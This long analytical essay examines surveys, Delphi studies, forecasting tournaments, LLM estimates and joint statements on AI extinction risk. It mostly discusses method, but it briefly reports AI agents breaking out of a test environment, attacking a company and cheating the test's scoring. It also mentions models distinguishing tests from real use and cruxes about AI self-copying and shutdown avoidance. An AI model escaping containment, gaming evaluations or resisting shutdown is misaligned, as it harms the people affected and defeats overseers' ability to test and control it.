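People also tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can stay at 5% until half of the respondents answer 10% or more, and then jump to 10%. Across the three versions, about 46.5% of respondents gave at least 10% in 2023 (calculated from the shares in the table), and 51% did in December 2024, so it would be misleading to say that AI researchers had become twice as worried. The increase is slightly larger than chance would usually produce with this many answers, but the response rate had fallen from 15% to 10%, and a small change in who replied could explain it.

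The median can also stay the same when the distribution of answers changes. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean probability of "extremely bad" outcomes in the five-outcome question fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who gave at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. The median was 5% in both years.

### How wording moves the forecasts

The wording of these surveys has its largest known effect on the dates respondents forecast. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when high-level machine intelligence would be feasible, and others when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The team fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves and found the year in which the average reached 50%.

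That year was 2047 for all tasks and 2116, 69 years later, for all occupations. But an occupation is either a complex task or a collection of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation, or come close.

The researchers do not know why the dates differ so much. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those asked about occupations first had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Picturing a surgeon may bring to mind difficulties that the phrase "every task" does not. The gap persisted in December 2024, when the dates were 2042 and 2098, according to Portfolio.

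Even reversing a question changes the answers. The team asked half of the respondents how many years it would take for the chance of high-level machine intelligence to reach a given level, such as 50%. It asked the other half how likely high-level machine intelligence was within a given number of years. The forecasts reached 50% after 17 years with the first wording and after 34 years with the second.

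Small probabilities may be even easier to shift. In a 2023 study by Ezra Karger and colleagues, college graduates saw examples of rare events, such as a person's one-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then estimated the risk of extinction from AI in the form "1 in X". Their answers were almost a million times lower than those of people who answered in the ordinary way. Some of the AI researchers who wrote 5% might have given a tiny figure if they had seen such examples.

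AI Impacts doubts that respondents who gave estimates of a few percent meant much smaller numbers. Someone who meant one in a million but felt obliged to enter a whole number would probably choose 0% or 1%. Many respondents gave 10% or more, and they are unlikely to have meant tiny numbers. People who had thought a lot about the subject, and had probably come across other rare risks, gave estimates similar to or slightly higher than those of other respondents. These are good reasons to think that the typical respondent saw a real chance of disaster. They do not show that anyone can tell a 5% chance of extinction from a 2% chance, and Grace and colleagues warn that the effects of question wording make even the averages an unreliable guide to the truth.

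### Asking for the greatest worry

The main question O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL asked was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" People answered in their own words rather than with probabilities. Of the 4,260 people in the analysis, 3,718 wrote something. The team tried sorting the answers with software, found the results unhelpful and sorted them by hand instead. One researcher sorted a tenth of the answers into 65 categories. After discussion, the team settled on 51 categories and used them for all the answers.

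Existential risk came sixteenth, with 3.4% of answers (rounded to 3% in the paper). Even malicious use, the most common worry, reached only 10.6%. No single category was likely to get a large share, because people could write anything and the researchers sorted their answers into 51 categories.

The ranking also depends on how finely the team divided the subject. O'Donovan and colleagues report that nearly 25% of answers fell into at least one of four categories about how people use AI: malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use. In the same way, they could have combined existential risk with alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%) and disempowerment (1.0%). The combined share would be between 4.0% and 10.4%, depending on how many answers fell into more than one category. At 10.4%, it would almost equal the share for malicious use.

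Not all of those answers are about a catastrophe. One person in the "advanced AI" category only called AGI the most interesting worry. AI Impacts counts permanent disempowerment together with extinction, while UCL gave disempowerment its own category, which matters when comparing the two surveys.

Even without these complications, 3% and a 5% median would be compatible. If 100 researchers each gave extinction a 5% chance but worried most about misinformation, the UCL figure for existential risk would be zero, and the AI Impacts median and mean would both be 5%. If instead three of them thought extinction was 90% likely and worried most about it, while the other 97 thought it impossible, the UCL figure would be 3%, and the AI Impacts median would be zero and the mean 2.7%. The share of researchers who worry most about a danger is therefore almost no guide to how likely the group thinks it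 is.

AI Impacts' own results largely show the same contrast, with researchers more worried about what people will do with AI than about losing control of it. In 2023 it also asked respondents how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information came top, with 86% saying it deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with the wrong goals came seventh in the ranking by extreme concern.

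Other answers from 2023 could be quoted accurately to support either an alarming or a reassuring account of AI risk. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that advanced AI will give people exactly what they ask for rather than what they want. A slim majority of respondents, 54%, thought this argument raised a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but respondents did not generally think the problem more valuable to work on today than others in AI. When asked how far people's concerns about future risks from AI come from misunderstanding AI research, 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely".

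O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal" technology rather than a potential superintelligence. The answers about researchers' main worry are good evidence that most don't worry most about extinction, but weaker evidence for this broader conclusion. In the same survey, 51% agreed that AGI was inevitable, and only 5% of that group named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. Many researchers seem to expect very capable AI but worry more about other things.

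### Predicting what a panel will say

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys the same group of experts. According to Insider.gr's Greek account of a Bloomberg article, the institute asks experts, experienced forecasters and the public for specific, checkable predictions, then measures their accuracy.

This is difficult with AGI, because people may still disagree about whether it exists after someone claims to have built it. The institute therefore asks members to predict what the panel itself will conclude. It defined AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. In April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panel members would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming the panel does agree by 2100, the median expert put the date at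 2050 and the median superforecaster at 2047.

The 2050 date assumes that agreement comes by 2100, so "experts expect AGI by 2050" leaves out a condition. For example, an expert might give an 80% chance of agreement by 2100 and think that, if it comes by then, it is as likely to come before 2050 as after. That expert's chance of agreement by 2050 is half of 80%, or 40%, and it doesn't reach 50% until some later year. The 80% is a typical member's estimate of the chance, not the share of members who expect AGI.

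A similar mistake is possible when people predict the share of a panel that will choose a certain answer, because the share can be misread as a probability. Suppose every member is certain that 30% of the panel will say in 2030 that progress is rapid. They might all be sure that progress will not be rapid and that 30% of their colleagues will wrongly say it is, so the 30% is not the chance they give to rapid progress. If asked whether most of the panel will call progress rapid, they would all put the chance at zero.

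Predicting the group's verdict gives members a definite event to forecast, but it adds a source of uncertainty. A member may be confident that AGI will arrive by 2040 but expect the others to argue over the definition for another decade. A reader interested in the technology then has to separate the member's view of AI from their view of the other experts.

### Objections to the extinction questions

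At least two computer scientists objected to the 2023 survey. Thomas Dietterich refused to take part. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part, but told Scientific American that the survey encouraged speculation about extinction and included no explanation of how it would happen. He also complained that the scenarios were unclear about what the imagined AI could do and when.

In reply to the criticism that its survey puts extinction in people's minds, AI Impacts says that half of the respondents answered questions about everyday dangers, such as misinformation and inequality, before they saw any mention of extinction. This answers the criticism only in part, because nobody can ask for the probability of extinction without mentioning it, and the UCL survey suggests that most researchers would not bring it up themselves. That is a reason not to treat the AI Impacts figures as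 a measure of how much researchers worry. It does not show that the probabilities are wrong, since people can have a sensible opinion about something they rarely think about.

Van Erven is right that different respondents may have had very different events in mind. But the total chance of a disaster includes causes that nobody has thought of, so even a question that named every known mechanism would leave out some of the risk. The loss-of-control version named one broad cause, and the answers to it were no lower than those to the general version.

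O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking for predictions at all. They argue that it reveals little about the variety and uncertainty of researchers' views and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. The criticism seems too harsh about variety, since AI Impacts publishes the full range of answers and also asked about other dangers. It is fairer about uncertainty, because someone who has studied the arguments for years and someone who is guessing can both write 5%, and the summary counts their answers equally.

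In AI Impacts' defence of its methods, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, agrees that the forecasts are rough and probably unreliable. She gives two reasons for collecting them anyway. People have often claimed that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk, and the answers show this is false. Governments also have to act on guesses about the future, and she would rather use the guesses of thousands of well-informed people than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision.

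The first reason is convincing because it requires only that many researchers take the risk seriously. The second depends on researchers guessing better than alternatives such as trained forecasters, which the survey cannot test.

### Opinions from before the events of 2026

Both teams were still publishing results in 2026 from answers they had collected in 2024. The respondents therefore answered before July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. According to SMARTmania, about 700 agents took part, mainly to find out how the test was scoring them and to cheat it. The respondents also answered before Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in September 2026 for AI development to slow down.

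These events might have raised researchers' estimates, or persuaded some of them that governments and companies would now act in time. Later polls cannot show whether either happened unless they repeat the old questions. Playtech reports that in a small Cybernews poll of October 2026, 30.4% of respondents found it "very plausible" that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3% found it "somewhat plausible". In a 2022 survey of language researchers by Julian Michael and colleagues, cited by Grace and colleagues, only 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

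The polls reached different people and described different events, so the difference in their results may not reflect a sharp rise in concern. "Plausible" is also a poor substitute for a number, since one person may use it for a 2% chance and another only for something they expect.

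## Whether discussion between experts brings agreement

The surveys described so far record what respondents thought when asked. Some of their disagreement might disappear if they could talk to one another. Two experts may give different probabilities because they have different events in mind, or because one has read a study that the other has not. A short conversation could resolve either difference. But experts may also share the same definitions, know the same facts and still disagree about how convincing an argument is.

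In a structured discussion, such as a Delphi study, experts exchange reasons and then answer again. This should reduce disagreement that came from misunderstanding, so any that remains is more likely to be real. Delphi studies keep answers anonymous to discourage people from simply giving way to a senior colleague or the majority.

### The Delphi study of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which Alexander Saeri and colleagues published in June 2026, is a three-round Delphi study. The team invited 826 people, some from a list of conference attendees, authors and professional contacts, and others whom participants suggested. Of these, 163 (20%) completed the survey. The other participants filled in a public self-nomination form or heard about the study through professional networks, so nobody can calculate a response rate for them.

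Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Nearly all of them had worked on AI risk for two years or more, and only nine said they worked at a frontier AI company. The panel therefore represents people who study or manage the risks, including some who volunteered, and provides little evidence of what AI researchers in general think.

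In September 2025 the experts rated the risks and could explain their ratings. In October they saw charts of everyone's answers along with the anonymous comments, and could revise their own ratings. The team repeated this step in November, and 214 people completed all three rounds.

The 24 risks ranged from biased decisions to AI systems that pursue their own goals. For each one, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how much harm they expected by late 2030. The levels covered ten kinds of harm, so a million deaths, $100 billion in losses and a worldwide collapse of democracy each counted as catastrophic.

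Experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The team deliberately left those efforts vague and acknowledges that experts may have imagined different policies.

The table shows the average chance of catastrophe for the five risks with the highest average severity. The second column gives the number of experts who said they had relevant knowledge.

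| Risk | Experts | Business as usual (95% interval) | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| False information | 71 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5% to 10% |

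"Dangerous capabilities" means abilities, such as deception or weapons design, that could cause mass harm through misuse or accident. "Competitive dynamics" means a race in which developers or states release unsafe systems. Mitigations cut the number of risks that reached 10% from 18 to 5, but none fell below 5%.

The interval of 16.9% to 26.4% shows how precisely the study estimated the average, not the range of expert opinion. A large panel can produce a narrow interval even if its members disagree widely. If all 120 experts rated dangerous capabilities, an interval of this width implies that their answers had a standard deviation, a measure of the typical distance from the average, of about 27 percentage points. If only 70 did, it would still be about 20. Individual estimates therefore typically differed from the average by about as much as the average itself.

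The experts may also have had different catastrophes in mind. One person could answer 20% while thinking of a very expensive cyberattack, and another while thinking of a permanent dictatorship. The researchers acknowledge this problem, and that the thresholds for different kinds of harm may not be equally bad. Earlier forecasting tournaments set the threshold at about 800 million deaths, and their estimates for 2030 were between 0.01% and 0.35%. Much of the difference probably comes from the definition, although the tournaments also asked different people.

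### What the Delphi panel agreed on

The panel agreed most about who is exposed to harm and who should prevent it. Experts rated seven groups, such as developers, governments and users, on five-point scales. The team counted a rating as consensus if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median and a majority were exactly on it. (One part of the paper sets that majority at 50% and another at 60%.)

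The experts reached consensus on 81% of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable", compared with 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". They mostly saw users and the wider public as the most vulnerable, and gave the main responsibility to governance bodies and the developers of general-purpose AI.

The team set no consensus threshold for severity, so they do not claim that experts agreed on how bad the risks are. According to the paper, experts disagreed sharply on the probability of catastrophe, especially for risks with no historical record, such as AI systems pursuing their own goals.

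Experts also disagreed about what to worry about most. When all of them chose up to three top concerns from the full list, only 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice, and 23.5% chose power centralisation, the second most common. Both shares are well above the roughly 12.5% that each risk would have received if everyone had picked three at random.

People rated severity, by contrast, only for the risks they said they knew about. This ensures that the raters know something about each subject, but the risks are harder to compare because a different group judged each one. Suppose specialists in every field gave their own subject a 20% chance of catastrophe and every other subject 5%. Every risk would then score 20%, although the panel as a whole considered each one much less dangerous. If one field attracted more anxious people than another, its risk would move up the ranking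 for that reason alone.

Environmental harm, for example, scored 12% with mitigations, the same as weapons and cyberattacks, but only 34 experts claimed knowledge of it. Their rating may reflect better knowledge or the worry that drew them to the subject.

The paper does not appear to report how much answers changed between rounds, which would show what the discussion achieved. To save time, the team pre-filled people's earlier answers in later rounds, so someone who left an answer unchanged may have reconsidered it carefully or not looked at it again.

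The written comments show that some misunderstanding remained. In a later round, one expert asked whether "harm" meant all the damage from an AI system or only the damage compared with a world without it. Their example was a formula for estimating kidney function that works badly for some patients, who may then miss out on a transplant. Without the formula, the alternative might be an expensive blood test that the patients' insurance would not cover. The formula could therefore count as harmful in one sense and helpful in the other, and a clearer definition would remove the ambiguity.

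Agreeing on definitions would not resolve other disagreements. Some experts thought that current kinds of AI could not have goals of their own, while others thought that AI systems with the wrong goals could become catastrophic quickly. The team expects better evidence to settle many disputes about who is vulnerable, but says that disputes about responsibility, such as how much blame a company deserves for supplying computing power to someone else's model, depend largely on values.

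### A tournament that rewarded persuasion

The Forecasting Research Institute tested persuasion more directly in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, and published the results in 2023. The 169 participants were roughly half superforecasters and half experts on dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they deliberated in four stages, with incentives to make accurate forecasts and to write explanations that improved other people's forecasts. These incentives gave participants reason both to persuade one another and to listen.

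Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute* reports very little convergence between experts and superforecasters on the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The experts ended with a median estimate of 3%, and the superforecasters with 0.38%.

By 2025, the outcomes of some short-term forecasts were known. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, the organisers scored 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI, and the superforecasters had underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

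| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts gave each of the four results between two and four times the probability that superforecasters did. All four depend largely on how quickly language models improved, so they are closer to a single test than to four separate ones, which would have been strong evidence that the experts understood AI better.

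Experts did worse than superforecasters on climate technology. The median expert had predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, and experts were further off. Another possible explanation for experts' better AI forecasts, then, is that they tend to expect rapid progress in general and happened to be right about AI.

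Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did not beat a simple rule that predicted no change, or one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast.

The organisers had also hoped to use short-term accuracy to judge whose long-term forecasts to trust, but accurate forecasters were no more or less worried about existential risk than inaccurate ones. The scores therefore weaken the case for preferring superforecasters on AI, but they do not show that the experts' 3% is closer to the truth. More questions will be settled in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts put the chance at 9% and superforecasters at 1%.

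### Eight weeks of looking for cruxes

Participants may have failed to converge because they had too little time. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many of them had never properly encountered the arguments about extinction from AI, and that a few months was not enough when they had many other questions to discuss.

The institute ran a smaller project on AI alone in April and May 2023. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it as an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The researchers recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI risk and 11 sceptics. The concerned group were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts.

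The participants read, debated online and held video calls for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The team defined this as either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million people, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. This definition is narrower than "severe disempowerment" in the AI Impacts surveys, because it excludes a future in which a large and prosperous population lives under the control of AI.

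The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%, but many participants said that the project's arguments had not caused their changes. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

Misunderstanding probably explains little of the remaining disagreement, at least among these 22 people. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, both during the project and in later surveys.

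The participants then looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds, that the world would settle by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues measured how useful each crux was by asking how likely people thought each answer was, and what they would believe afterwards. In one of their examples, a concerned person puts the risk at 25% and thinks an event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, their estimate will fall to 6.2%, and if it does not, their estimate will rise to 29.7%. The average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, has to equal the person's current estimate:

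0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

Someone who expects the answer to make them less worried on average should already be less worried. For at least half of the people in each group, the team found a question about this informative or better. By the team's measure, an informative question is worth 5% to 10% as much as being told for certain whether the catastrophe will happen.

Even when a question matters to both sides, they can expect its answer to narrow the gap between them only if they disagree about how likely each answer is. If they agree on those probabilities, neither side expects its view to change on average.

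Suppose a concerned person who puts the risk at 25% thinks a test has a 50% chance of finding a dangerous ability in an AI system. They would move to 30% if the test found it and to 20% if it did not. A sceptic who puts the risk at 1% thinks the test has a 10% chance of finding the ability, and would move to 5.5% if it did and to 0.5% if it did not. The gap between them is now 24 percentage points. After the test, the average gap would be 22 points by the concerned person's odds and 20 points by the sceptic's. Each expects their own estimate to stay the same on average and the other's to move closer to it.

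The project's best crux of this kind was the similar question of whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a comparable group would find before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Sceptics would take such a demonstration more seriously than theoretical arguments, and concerned participants would be reassured if years of progress passed without one. The team expected the answer to narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points, or by about 5%.

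That is a small effect for one of the best questions that 22 people could find in eight weeks, and it suggests that the next few years of evidence will not settle most of the dispute. Events before 2030 could still change the participants' minds, because the 5% is an average over both possible answers, and participants may have missed better questions. The two groups also wanted different evidence. Concerned participants cared most about progress in alignment research, while sceptics cared most about lethal technologies and AI systems that had been caught seeking power. Popular topics such as AI's effect on the economy were not strong cruxes for either group.

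The groups were much closer about the distant future. Both thought that AI would very probably outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 (the median probability was 90% for sceptics and 88% for the concerned). The median probability that AI would cause human extinction, halve the population or make human life very unhappy within the next thousand years was 30% among sceptics and 40% among the concerned. They disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median date of 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics.

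This disagreement reflected different starting assumptions. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning, while concerned participants started from what happened to other large animals when humans arrived. Both comparisons are reasonable, and no event before 2030 is likely to show which one fits AI. Some sceptics still considered even a 1% risk far too high, so people who disagree widely about the probability may still agree that governments should act.

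In both groups, one of the most informative cruxes was whether members' own peers would change their minds. The researchers think the most likely reason is that people would take such a change as a sign of new evidence. Doing so is sensible, but it makes opinions within each group less independent, so agreement within a group is weaker evidence.

*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg and Karger, 2025) is a peer-reviewed version of the project. The project's result is not unusual for an adversarial collaboration. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of participants in such projects across science said someone had changed their beliefs, 24% said no one had and 41% said it was complicated. Many of those scientists could run experiments together and learn when each theory held, which people who disagree about human extinction cannot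 do.

### One evening at Harvard

People who have not yet thought much about the subject seem easier to persuade. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports on an event at Harvard on 11 March 2026, where about 180 people came to a talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book and is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a member of Harvard's physics department, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

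Of those present, 89 answered the same survey before and after. Their average estimate of existential risk, on the adapted AI Impacts question, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and the median rose from the 40% to 60% band to the 60% to 80% band. Most did not change their answers, but 29 raised them and six lowered them. The effect depended on how much respondents had already heard about the subject.

| Previous familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (percentage points) |
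|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Although the audience was self-selected, the changes are informative because the survey compared people with themselves. However, the audience had just heard a speaker argue for one answer, and may have felt some pressure to give it, even anonymously. Soares and Kestin also wrote the paper, so the speaker helped to evaluate his own event. The survey didn't test whether the changes lasted. The "experts" were ten people who described themselves that way, and only two changed their answers.

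It is still plausible that discussion changes people's views less when they already know the arguments, and this fits the result of the adversarial collaboration. An argument has its largest effect the first time someone hears it. People who already know it have usually decided how much weight to give it, so even another 80 hours of discussion changes little.

Discussion at the Harvard event made the groups' estimates less alike. Beforehand, people's estimates were not noticeably related to how familiar they were with the subject. Afterwards, those who knew least gave higher estimates than those who knew most, though everyone had heard the same discussion. Confidence also rose, especially among those with little previous knowledge, even though about an hour of discussion had given them no way to check whether their new estimates were better.

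### When agreement comes from a shared source

The closest agreement on the probability of extinction comes from AI systems. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers the general AI Impacts question, word for word. He asked each model five times and averaged its answers. The median was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Among the 1,321 AI researchers who answered the same question in 2023, the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

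The standard deviation was 4.6 percentage points for the models and 23.0 for the researchers. Averaging five answers makes each model look more consistent than a person who answers once, but this explains little of the difference. A rough correction, using the study's figures for how much a model's answers varied, raises the models' standard deviation to about 5.8, a quarter of the researchers'.

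By the standard that Miller and Goldman apply to human experts, the close agreement among these 241 sources is much weaker evidence than it appears, because the models did not reach their answers independently. Developers train them on much of the same text, which probably includes the published surveys, and then adjust them in similar ways to give acceptable answers. In 18% of cases, the short explanation given with an answer referred to surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements, and warns that AI systems may give people the impression of a consensus that does not exist among humans.

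Two findings are harder to explain if the models are simply repeating published estimates. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, rising from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. When models did more reasoning before answering, their best estimate barely changed, but the upper end of their stated uncertainty range rose. Kauk considers that newer models may have some knowledge of their own abilities, but his data cannot distinguish this from differences in training. Newer models also agreed more closely with one another, perhaps because they are better informed or because they share more sources. He suggests training models without the published estimates to see whether their answers stay near 10%.

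Copying of this kind could also affect future surveys of people. The Delphi team used a language model to summarise the experts' comments for other participants, who could also read the originals. An expert who asks a chatbot about extinction before answering a survey will probably see a figure near 10%. If that figure influences their answer, the new survey will partly repeat the old ones, and the experts will seem to agree more than they would have on their own.

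## Joint statements and assessment reports

Surveys collect separate answers, which someone else then compares to see how far the experts agree. Experts who write or sign a joint text agree on the wording before adding their names. This makes their agreement easy to see, but a list of names contains no information about anyone else. Surveyors can report how many people they invited, how many replied and how many of those disagreed. If 350 people sign a statement, the organisers may have asked 400 people or 40,000, and the list would look the same. Researchers who refused because they thought the statement was false are missing from the list, as are those who never opened the email.

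### The one-sentence statement of 2023

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the best-known joint statement on AI risk on 30 May 2023. Its signatories endorsed a single sentence, which said that the world should make it "a global priority" to reduce the danger that AI causes human extinction, as it should with other threats to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers said that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a short statement would open up discussion and show experts how many others took those risks seriously.

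More than 350 people had signed the statement when it came out, and others signed later. The organisers listed AI scientists separately from other notable figures. The scientists included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work that underlies modern AI. The third, Yann LeCun, did not sign. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed, as did Bill Gates and the philosophers David Chalmers and Daniel Dennett.

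These signatories agreed only that AI poses some risk of extinction and that reducing it deserves attention worldwide. They did not have to give a probability or a date, explain how extinction would happen, or rank the risk above the harm that AI already does. They did not endorse any policy either, so a campaigner who wanted to ban advanced AI and an executive who planned to build it could both sign. Someone who put the risk at 1% and someone who put it at 50% could also both sign, if each thought that was too high.

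Some signatories may not have accepted the part about extinction. A few days after signing, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote on his blog that he did not think AI threatened human extinction. He had understood the sentence to mean that people should take AI seriously without panicking, as they should with pandemics and nuclear war. The short wording made the long list of names possible, but it also means that the signatories may not all have agreed on the same claim.

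Critics suspected that some executives signed because a warning about extinction also makes their products seem powerful. That may explain some signatures, but it poorly explains Hinton's, because he had left Google weeks earlier to speak freely about the dangers. The statement is good evidence that many leading researchers are willing to treat extinction as a serious subject under their own names, which takes more commitment than answering anonymously. Measuring what share of researchers agree requires a survey.

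### Twenty-two authors on an "intelligence explosion"

Researchers who co-write a longer text commit themselves to more claims. In September 2026, Chan, Winter and colleagues argued in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that governments should urgently prepare for AI systems that do most or all of the research needed to build better AI. They say this could lead to an intelligence explosion, in which years of progress happen within months or less.

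The 22 authors include Hinton and Bengio. Four list an AI company among their employers: Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, and Jack Clark and the economist Anton Korinek of Anthropic. The others work at universities, research institutes and policy organisations. Most of the best-known authors are computer scientists, but the group also includes the philosopher Hilary Greaves and Christoph Winter of the Institute for Law & AI. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), Pachocki, Clark and Horvitz signed in a personal capacity.

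The authors agree that as AI systems get better at research, they act like a larger and faster workforce, which then builds still better systems. But each advance tends to be harder to find than the last, so the outcome depends on which effect is stronger. Economists summarise this balance as r, the returns to research effort. Once AI does all the research, progress fades if r is below 1, continues at a steady pace if r is exactly 1, and accelerates if r is above 1.

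Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times faster within about 18 months. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. They stress that these estimates rest on limited data and simplified models.

They also call the evidence mixed on whether a shortage of computing power for experiments would stop the acceleration, and they know of no direct evidence on how much slow steps, such as three-month training runs, would hold it back. They agree that an intelligence explosion is possible and serious enough to prepare for, but given these gaps they do not claim that it will happen.

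Similarly, all the authors endorse three policy priorities: finding out how far companies have automated their research, developing ways to steer and limit an explosion, and preparing society for its effects. Most of the specific measures, such as auditors inside companies or limits on how much capabilities may increase in a given period, are ones governments "should consider", so an author can support the priorities and still doubt many of the measures.

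Employees of AI companies who ask for outside control of those companies are arguing at least partly against their employers' interests, which makes their support more informative. Rules can also protect established firms, though, and the paper warns that a badly designed system could let a government slow down every company except its favourite. But as with the 2023 statement, nobody outside the project knows who declined to join. HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă* points out that LeCun took no part, but he may have disagreed or may not have been asked.

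### How the International AI Safety Report is made

An assessment report reviews existing research and describes what that research supports, including where experts disagree. The main example for AI is the International AI Safety Report. The British government commissioned Bengio to lead it after the first AI Safety Summit in November 2023. The second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), appeared in February 2026.

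More than 30 countries and international organisations, including China, the European Union and the United Nations, nominated members of an advisory panel. The nominees give technical feedback, while the chair and 33 named writers write the report. Outside specialists check early drafts. Senior researchers, the advisory panel, and reviewers from industry and civil society then comment on a combined draft. The industry reviewers included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The writers use comments "where appropriate" and have full control of the content, so neither governments nor companies can veto a finding.

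The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) notice says the writers should acknowledge where and why experts disagree and present the debate objectively. They should try to reach consensus but can record dissenting views where differences remain. A disclaimer in the 2026 edition states that the text does not necessarily represent the views of any individual contributor or the chair. The report therefore shows what a team of experts thinks the research supports, but readers cannot assume that a particular contributor agrees with a particular sentence.

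Its findings differ in how firmly the writers state them:

| Status | Examples |
|---|---|
| Stated as established | AI systems have improved, especially in mathematics and programming. People misuse AI for scams, fraud and blackmail. Safety testing before release has become harder, because more models can tell tests from real use. |
| Uncertain | Progress before 2030 could slow, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically. Nobody has good data on how common or severe the harm from AI-generated criminal content is. |
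| Disputed | Economists disagree about whether new jobs will make up for those that AI replaces. In the 2025 edition, experts also disagreed about how much extra danger comes from models that anyone can download. |

Uncertainty is different from dispute. Experts can all agree that nobody knows how fast AI will improve, whereas in a dispute they draw opposing conclusions from similar evidence. Surveys that collect only probability estimates tend to obscure this difference.

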